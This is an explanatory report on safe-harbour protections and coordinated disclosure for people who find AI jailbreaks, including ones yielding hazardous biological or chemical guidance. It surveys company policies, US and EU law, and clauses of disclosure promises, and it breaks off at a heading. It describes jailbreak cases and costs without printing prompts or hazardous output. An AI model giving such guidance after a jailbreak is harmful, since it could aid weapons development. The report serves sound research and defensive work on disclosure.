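# Safe-Harbour Reporting for AI Vulnerabilities, Including Sensitive Biological Findings

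## Why people who find flaws in AI systems need protection

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, that people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly will not be sued, prosecuted or locked out of their accounts. Many software companies make this promise to security researchers. AI companies have only partly extended it to people who test how a model behaves, and this gap matters most for findings that could themselves help someone do harm, such as findings about biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term differently, for the lighter penalties given to organisations that uncover their own violations through auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. Because that arrangement protects the organisation under audit, an outsider who finds a flaw in somebody else's model needs a different kind of protection.

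Suppose a researcher who doesn't work for an AI company finds a single prompt that makes several companies' models give hazardous biological guidance, and wants the companies to fix the problem. Whom can the researcher tell, what are the risks of telling them, and how much may the researcher publish?

Someone who finds a prompt that exposes a flaw in several companies' models has no comfortable way to report it. Telling one company leaves the other models exposed. Telling all of them may mean looking up individual employees' email addresses, a search that *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) describes. The testing has probably already broken every company's rules. Posting the prompt online would alert all the companies at once, but it would also give the prompt to anyone who wanted to use it before the companies could react.

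In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a prompting technique that bypassed its model's protections across many kinds of request. Screenshots in the email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

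### The basic terms

The researcher in the invented case has found a flaw, meaning any unwanted behaviour or weakness of an AI system, whether or not it is a security problem. A chatbot that makes up a court ruling also has a flaw. The researcher's biological finding is also a vulnerability, because someone could exploit it to cause harm. Companies try to stop their models from giving dangerous help by training them to refuse and by filtering inputs and outputs. These measures are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A jailbreak can be universal without working on many companies' models, and vice versa.

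Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. In computer security, the term used to describe a group authorised to attack, but AI researchers also apply it to outsiders who may have no one's permission. It therefore matters whether their work is good-faith research, meaning testing done to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice wrote a similar definition for security flaws in 2022. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy (its list of permitted and forbidden uses) normally disallows.

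### How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

Software researchers and software companies argued over the same three questions for about two decades. In November 1988 a worm written by a Cornell student, Robert Morris, infected several thousand computers. In response, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ordered the creation of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh, which has received vulnerability reports and coordinated their disclosure ever since. Some researchers thought this process was too slow and too quiet. In 1993 they gained a mailing list, Bugtraq, with a policy of publishing vulnerabilities regardless of what the vendor did, a practice known as full disclosure.

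Security researchers and the organisations whose systems they tested have both done damage. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, reports that David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a database server at a 2002 conference and later realised that whoever wrote the Slammer worm might have used it as a template. Organisations went to court. When Mike Lynn presented a way to take control of Cisco's routers in 2005, Cisco had the slides cut out of the conference materials and took legal action, alleging that he had disclosed trade secrets. In 2008 the Boston transit authority obtained a restraining order against three MIT students days before they were to speak about weaknesses in its tickets, although they had met its representatives to discuss them. The authority had attached the students' slides to its complaint, and the slides leaked.

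As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that rule, with room for exceptions, because finders often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act if no one qualified will disclose the flaw responsibly. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed period of secrecy, called the embargo. CERT/CC summarises the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated disclosure" in 2010, in place of the more loaded "responsible disclosure". By then researchers had also begun to demand payment, under the slogan "No More Free Bugs", and discussion turned to the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders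 for reports of flaws within a stated scope.

A 90-day embargo on publishing vulnerabilities became customary after Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in anyone's software, adopted it in 2014. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five exceptions in twelve years.

That custom is now changing. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, because AI has made it more likely that an attacker will find the same bug during the embargo. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a window of 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both policies cover software bugs that the two companies report to others, and neither sets a timetable for a jailbreak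 that an outsider reports to an AI company.

### Four ways AI flaws differ

The bargain for reporting software flaws rests on four assumptions: a researcher can look for a flaw without breaking the rules, someone identifiable can fix it, the fix ends the problem, and the details are then fairly safe to share. Each assumption is less reliable for AI flaws.

A security researcher can often buy a product and take it apart at home, but most leading AI models run on their developer's servers, so a tester needs an account. The usage policy forbids requesting the output that a test of the safeguards has to request. Breaking that policy also breaches the terms of service, and the company may close the account or sue. The researcher in the invented case could not have confirmed the finding without requesting hazardous biological guidance. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since nobody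 can suspend a copy on the tester's own machine. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason why so much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which concerns health chatbots, adds rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHAs to the obstacles. Testing through the programming interface avoids some of them, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in the product people use.

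One flaw can also affect many models. The same problem arose in software in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the internet's address system that affected many vendors. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response, and the vendors released their patches on the same day, though details still leaked onto a blog. AI researchers have had no such routine. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers repeatedly asked them where to send flaws that implicated several developers. Often the reports had to go to several places, each with its own form. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also treats the transfer of flaws between models as a reason to build coordination centres for AI.

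A developer's fix may also be partial, because it can block the prompt in the report and leave a similar one working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Safeguards are improving, but unevenly. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Adam Gleave that also tests models for developers, estimated the cost of attacking four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

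Experts disagree about how much of this is unavoidable. Google has argued that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks badly because fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The difference between jailbreaks and software bugs is also not absolute, since Project Zero has just stopped tying its deadlines to whether a bug is fixed, partly because it and the vendors so often disagreed. But an embargo that ends "when the flaw is fixed" is still much vaguer for a jailbreak than for most software bugs.

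The last difference, and the one that makes biology so hard, is that the evidence can itself be dangerous. Attack code for a software bug loses most of its usefulness once users install the patch, but hazardous biological guidance remains dangerous after every company has repaired its model, because the danger lies in the biology. Such guidance is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The researcher therefore holds a sensitive prompt and the models' sensitive answers, and a fix makes only the prompt less dangerous. Yet a company can hardly judge how serious the report is without seeing some of the answers. The law creates a further problem for evidence involving sexual images of children, real or synthetic, because merely possessing or submitting it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems for *FLARE-AI* and found that few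 gave reporters any guidance on such cases.

### What the 2024 study found

Most of the early evidence that these problems harm researchers comes from the 2024 paper on safe harbours by Longpre and colleagues, who compared the published policies of seven developers at the beginning of that year. All seven had a usage policy, but they differed in what a researcher could expect after breaking it.

| Developer | Safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave some reason for blocking a user or prompt | Offered an appeal |
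|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; "academic model safety research" added in January 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None as such, but stress testing allowed if testers reported the results | No | No | No |

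Only Inflection offered both a reason and an appeal, but it had no safe harbour. Anthropic and Meta each kept the discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, the question a researcher would most need settled beforehand.

The authors also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, most often Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people concerned, but they describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

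There were also less visible effects. Researchers waited to see what happened to whoever reported first. Some studied milder subjects than the ones they thought important, and some shared their results only with close contacts, so the most sensitive findings spread late or not at all.

This is weak evidence of how common any of it was, because the accounts came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, this leaves out everyone who lacked access, chose other work or stayed away for fear of liability. Measuring deterrence would require counting those people. The authors give no rate of suspension and no figure for abandoned projects. They were also arguing that companies should commit to neither suing nor suspending good-faith researchers, and the artist, Reid Southen, is one of them. They do report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, which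 counts against their argument. The policy comparison is better supported because it relies on documents that anyone could read.

### What has changed since

OpenAI responded first, widening its safe harbour after reading a draft of the paper, though the paper still found the scope ambiguous. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection across the industry. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, concluded that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, even though many companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The brief relies on the same seven-company review, so it adds little independent evidence.

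A broader survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, many of them far smaller than the seven. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The policies that did address such problems usually accepted the ones that resemble ordinary security bugs. Of these policies, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

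By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both paying for reports of biological jailbreaks, under non-disclosure agreements, and the *FLARE-AI* group had built a tool that can send one report to several developers. The researcher in the invented case therefore has more places to report a finding than in 2024, but permission to do the testing has lagged behind. *Testing the Black Box* compares independent AI evaluators in 2026 to security researchers before safe-harbour norms matured, because their work has clear public value but "no reliable permission pathway".

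## The laws and contracts a researcher can fall foul of

The researcher in the invented case tested the companies' models from ordinary accounts. This almost certainly broke the companies' terms of service but probably didn't break US anti-hacking or copyright law. Continuing to test after a company has told the researcher to stop may break anti-hacking law. Rules on weapons and exports apply less to the prompting than to what the researcher does with the answers.

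### Terms of service

Sending a prompt that the company's terms forbid is a breach of contract. The company's quickest remedy is to close the researcher's account, which it can do without going to court or proving harm. Researchers' other work often depends on the same access, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so losing it may harm them more than a lawsuit would.

A lawsuit over prompts alone would seldom be worth bringing. A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show what the breach cost it, and a few hundred prompts from a paying customer cost very little. Larger claims tend to concern publication. In 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the platform and published reports about hate speech there. X alleged a breach of its terms and sought tens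 of millions of dollars for advertising that it said the reports had driven away. After the group had spent eight months defending itself, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X had sued to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

A company can waive its own terms completely, but only if it promises both not to sue the researcher (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the researcher's account (a technical safe harbour). If it promises only not to sue, it can still suspend the account.

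### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US anti-hacking statute. It prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and private parties can also sue under it after suffering a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year. Researchers long feared that breaching terms of service would be enough for prosecution or a lawsuit. The argument was that any use the terms did not permit would exceed authorised access, so a company could in effect define a federal crime through its terms.

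The Supreme Court largely rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the Act, because people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. Under this test, a subscriber who may send prompts to a chatbot does not exceed authorised access by sending them, whatever their purpose.

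Two legal questions remain open for people who test AI models. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorised or only a technical barrier can. A company could also argue that its safeguards are a technical barrier, since they are code that blocks certain answers. That argument would be stronger against a prompt that extracts another customer's data than against one that produces biological guidance, because the model composes the guidance on request rather than retrieving it from a restricted part of the system. HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes testers as working in a "legal gray area". HackerOne runs bug bounties and sells AI red teaming, so clearer rules would help its business.

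### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, has contained two protections that people often treat as one.

Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the contractual terms of a web service open to the public. Such breaches include embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. This protection applies regardless of the user's motives, so it covers tests for racial bias as well as tests for jailbreaks.

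The other change is that prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. This made formal policy of what the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, calls a longstanding informal position. The defendant must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of service or its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

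This second protection may well not cover safety testing that is not security testing. The definition requires researchers to test for a security flaw or vulnerability, and it mentions safety only as a purpose for which they may use the results. A chatbot that gives worse housing advice to Black tenants has a flaw that hardly fits this definition. A jailbreak that yields biological guidance fits better, because someone could exploit it, but the policy doesn't mention jailbreaks.

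The Justice Department has shown sympathy but has not changed its charging policy. In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* asked it to protect independent testing of AI trustworthiness. That October, Nicole Argentieri, a senior official in the criminal division, said her staff were revising their 2017 guidance on vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover AI systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. But that guidance is for organisations that set up such programmes, and is not a rule about whom to charge. In October 2025 HackerOne told the White House's science office that no one had yet extended the protection to such testing. It has since tried a voluntary framework for companies, which CyberScoop described in 2026.

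The contract protection makes this gap less serious for most testers, but the gap matters once a company has told someone to stop. If the company expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. The federal appeals court for the western states had reached a similar result in 2016, when it ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after such a letter. A notice banning a user could well have the same effect. Opening a second account after a ban, as the artist Reid Southen did during his work on Midjourney, is therefore riskier than sending the prompts that led to the ban. The researcher would then have to rely on the good-faith protection, which depends on what counts as a security flaw.

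Even then, nobody can enforce the policy in court against the United States, as the chapter states at its end, and a future administration could withdraw it. The policy's factors favouring prosecution include threats to public health and a risk of bodily harm, which a biological finding could easily suggest to a prosecutor. The policy also doesn't affect civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime statutes.

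A company's waiver can protect a researcher more than the policy does. The offences most relevant to testers depend on a lack of authorisation, so a company that authorises testing of its own computers beforehand removes the basis for its own civil claim and most of the basis for a prosecution.

### Copyright law and the exemption that failed

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the violation was wilful and for financial gain. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption.

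For the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another exemption, to let researchers study biases in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Longpre supported him but asked for a wider exemption covering discrimination, copyright infringement, synthetic content and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The telecommunications agency NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, also backed an exemption. Opponents included an app developers' association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover any disc player containing AI.

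The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright. But an exemption helps only people whom section 1201 obstructs, and she found that it didn't obstruct these researchers. The obstacles were the companies' terms of service and their control of their own platforms.

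She reached that view by examining the three kinds of barrier that the supporters had named:

- **Account checks** do control access to a work. But a tester who logs in with valid credentials satisfies the check and doesn't bypass it, even on a new account opened after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the point agree. Hacking the login system would be another matter.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time, only require users to hold back. A script that spaces out its requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to write one.
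- **Safeguards** don't control access to a work either, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them. On the evidence before the Register, the system processes a jailbreak just as it processes any other prompt.

The supporters also had little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. They cited *Masterkey*, a study of chatbot jailbreaks that cut short its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspension. *Masterkey* didn't report any trouble with testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, or say that fear of the law had stopped any tests. Southen had finished his project on his new accounts, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. The Register also quoted Longpre and colleagues' remark that legal safe harbours don't prevent account suspensions.

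The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning because the Office had in effect said that common testing techniques don't violate section 1201. That reading is fair, although the center convenes the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the exemption. But the Register's opinion doesn't bind a court, she called parts of the evidence thin, and she considered only models that companies host on their own servers. She added that she was not approving of second accounts, only placing them outside section 1201. They may be a serious problem under the CFAA, as the cease-and-desist rule shows.

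Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, four months before the decision, that testers would still face liability under the CFAA even with an exemption. They wanted Congress to add generative AI to the safe harbour for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They reported that several companies had said they would change nothing until the government made them. Their case for legislation is weaker where they argue that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That is plausible for many flaws, but a biological test can itself produce guidance that did not exist in that form before, which the tester then has to keep secret.

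The Register invited the supporters to return with better evidence in the next round. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters of these requests must file their evidence by December 7, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The Office's summary names only one of the ten classes, on repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. The existing security research exemption looks set to continue until October 2030. It is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices.

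A company can waive section 1201 for software whose copyright it owns, because circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority.

### What no company can waive

A company can give permission only for what it controls. If a prompt works on five companies' models, the researcher needs five waivers, and even those may not be enough. In its comments to the Copyright Office, HackerOne raised the case of a developer that welcomes research while a business running its own copy of the model does not. A cloud provider that hosts a model also has its own terms. Customers whose private data appears in an answer may have claims, and so may the owner of a copyrighted image that a test reproduces.

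A company also can't promise that the state won't prosecute. Its permission matters when the offence depends on a lack of authorisation, as under the CFAA, but biological weapons offences don't depend on that. US law makes it a crime to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It is also a federal crime to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction while intending that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient plans to. Because both offences depend on intent or knowledge, a researcher who tests in good faith and reports in confidence should be safe from them.

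The US select agent rules restrict who may possess, use or transfer listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with certain genetic material, whether or not the person has such a motive. They don't cover written guidance, so prompting a chatbot doesn't breach them. But a researcher who tested the model's guidance in a laboratory might need government registration and approval.

Export controls cover information as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations can require a licence to send certain non-public technology for producing listed pathogens or toxins out of the country. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rules exclude information that is already published, so a confidential email to a company's safety team, which may include foreign nationals, could need a licence, while the same facts in a public journal normally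 would not. If the model has only repeated the open literature, its answer should also fall outside the rules, but deciding that takes an expert. It is safer to leave the technical detail out of the first report and ask the company how to send it.

### Protection in other jurisdictions

US states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, but their laws do little for people who test those models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states. Four are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an AI model. Disclose.io campaigns for such protection, but it based its review on the texts of the bills.

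Disclose.io's main worry is that the measures will indirectly give AI companies another reason to refuse requests that merely look like hacking. Several measures require developers to plan for cyberattacks that could kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No authorised security test comes close to causing that much harm, but companies try to prevent such attacks by restricting the capabilities that might lead to them. Disclose.io labels this effect an inference and notes that the companies refused such requests before the bills existed. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, and so excludes authorised tests.

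The review concerns researchers who use a model to test something else, such as a client's network. Researchers who test the model itself gain just as little. Michigan's bill exempts "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deploying one. This helps a developer that tests its own model but gives outsiders no right to test it.

The European Union comes closer to a safe harbour in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate legally or technically for their testing or publications. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company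 may delay publication by at most 30 working days, unless disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk. A biological finding could well fall under that exception.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It also protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own published criteria, so an outsider who opens an account and finds a jailbreak can't rely on it. For that person, national criminal law matters more. The preamble to the 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems states that a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 went further and shielded people who look for security vulnerabilities and report them under set conditions. Both laws refer to security, so, as with the US policy, it is unclear whether they cover other AI flaws.

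In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has no good-faith or public-interest defence. A tester with a valid account has the company's consent to use the model, but whether breaking the company's terms undoes that consent is less clear than in the United States. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

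### Why whistleblower laws rarely help outsiders

Some AI laws protect people who report dangers, but mainly people who work for the company concerned. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, but the person must have learned of the breach through work.

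Whistleblower laws mainly restrain employers, by forbidding them to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for speaking up. An outside researcher has no job at the AI company to protect. If the researcher works at a university, a whistleblower law might stop the university from dismissing them, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from closing their account. The EU directive also covers testers the company hires on contract, while the California law is written for employees.

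Applied to the invented case, and assuming that the researcher lives in the United States, the risks look like this:

| Risk | Who can enforce it | Can a company waive it? | Position of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | Each company, by suspension or lawsuit | Yes, for its own service | Almost certainly in breach at every company; suspension is likelier than a lawsuit |
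| CFAA, civil claim | A company with a large enough loss | Yes, by authorising the testing | Weak claim at first; stronger after a ban or a cease-and-desist letter |
| CFAA, prosecution | Federal prosecutors | Largely, because authorisation removes the usual basis for a charge | Unlikely under the 2022 policy, unless the researcher continues after being told to stop |
| State computer-crime law | State prosecutors and, in some states, the company | Largely, for the same reason | Varies by state; the 2022 policy doesn't apply |
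| DMCA section 1201 | Anyone injured; prosecutors if the violation was wilful and for gain | Yes, for software it owns | Unlikely on the Register's reasoning, which courts need not follow |
| Claims by cloud hosts, other businesses or customers | Those parties | No | Small unless the test exposed their data or broke their terms |
| Biological weapons law and select agent rules | Prosecutors and regulators | No | Prompting and confidential reporting should be safe; laboratory checks may need approval |
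| Export controls | The Commerce Department and prosecutors | No | Possible if the report contains non-public technical detail and reaches a foreign national |

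## What a safe-harbour promise says, clause by clause

A company can remove most of a researcher's legal risk on its own service, but how much it removes depends on the wording of its promise. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted a promise for AI companies to adopt. It combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one and lists what the researcher must do in return.

### The company's legal commitments

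The legal half of the promise commits the company not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The word "threaten" matters because a company that promised only not to sue could still send a cease-and-desist letter. Such a letter is easy to send, and the Justice Department treats access after one as unauthorised.

The company also declares the research authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, and gives up any claim under section 1201 of the DMCA. That declaration would remove most of the risk under the CFAA and make it harder for the company to call the testing hacking in another dispute. OpenAI had recently sought to have claims dismissed in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against it by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

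Wording can easily narrow a promise. The draft authorises "your security research", although it was meant to protect safety research too. A company that copied the sentence could argue that it had never authorised a test for biased housing advice.

The company then waives any part of its terms of use and usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for research done under the disclosure policy. A researcher could therefore ask the model for hazardous guidance to show that the safeguards fail. The waiver wouldn't cover someone who sent the same prompts to collect training data for a rival model.

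Finally, if someone else sues the researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. The company does not promise money or a lawyer. Researchers who need a lawyer can apply to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a non-profit that Disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* lists as a partner.

The code-hosting company GitHub offers more protection against other parties in its bug bounty terms. Before it shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets that party to commit not to sue. This would help the researcher in the invented case, whose report to one AI company concerns several others. GitHub also promises not to sue or alert the police over accidental violations of its policy, whereas the 2024 draft protects only people who comply.

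### What the researcher owes in return

The researcher must test only systems in scope, report what they find promptly, and avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or violating anyone's privacy. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. If a vulnerability exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

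These duties come from software security and leave gaps for biology. After the 90 days, the researcher may publish anything the law doesn't forbid, which could include a good deal of hazardous biological guidance. Longpre and colleagues mention that disclosure policies typically have further criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but their draft contains none. The duty to stop and delete applies only to other people's data, so a researcher who had obtained one dangerous answer could go on to collect fifty and keep them all.

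Anthropic's disclosure policy sets a more general limit. Researchers may take only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For a biological jailbreak, that would mean stopping once the model has clearly begun to help.

How soon a researcher has enough evidence depends on the claim. One answer may prove that a jailbreak works, but proving that it is universal takes many questions. The researcher also has to give the company enough information to reproduce the problem, and the prompt is usually sufficient. A sensible rule for biology would let the researcher delete the answers as soon as the company has reproduced them, but none of these texts contains such a rule.

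### HackerOne's two statements

Companies that run disclosure programmes on HackerOne's platform can adopt a standard promise instead of writing their own. The Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which dates from 2022, covers security research on websites, programming interfaces, infrastructure and other software. Since 20 January 2026, companies have also been able to adopt the AI Research Safe Harbor, alone or alongside the older statement. It covers tests of a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. HackerOne explains that good-faith AI research deserves protection "even if it does not constitute traditional security research", which closes the gap left by the Justice Department's policy.

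According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt the AI statement agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. These commitments closely match the legal half of the 2024 draft. They apply only to AI systems the adopting company owns or controls.

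HackerOne's help page on both statements also lists three rules for a good safe harbour, worded for security research.

Protection should apply by default to all good-faith research that the researcher discloses ethically. Some programmes instead protect only researchers who accept their terms, often when submitting a report, which leaves it unclear whether earlier testing is covered. This is a particular problem for AI testers, who have usually broken the usage policy before they have anything to report.

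The company alone should not decide whether an action was in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call this the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. HackerOne wants the two sides to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to best practices and standards. But this condition is far from universal. Disclose.io describes safe harbour as protecting people who act in good faith "as the recipient defines it". Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" in its bounty rules, although it says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows them.

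A company also shouldn't be able to withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, reasoning that the protection never applied in such a case. A company that regrets its promise can therefore still argue that the researcher never met the conditions.

Adopting either statement does not change a programme's scope. A company could display HackerOne's AI badge and still list jailbreaks as out of scope, and a researcher who tested for them would break the duty to stay in scope. Researchers therefore have to read the programme's scope as well as the promise.

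It is hard to tell who has adopted the AI statement, because HackerOne's help page doesn't list adopters and the badge appears only on each programme's own page. The older statement is on by default for new programmes, while companies have to opt in to the AI one. Even so, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older statement in only 171 of 590 programmes (29%). The audit covered only the programmes visible to one researcher's account, and pwnkit keeps its raw data private.

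No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting the AI statement. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's former disclosure programme lists the older statement as adopted and leaves the AI statement's entry empty. But that programme has closed and reports now go to Anthropic's bug bounty, so the empty entry is weak evidence about Anthropic's current position.

### Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about good faith

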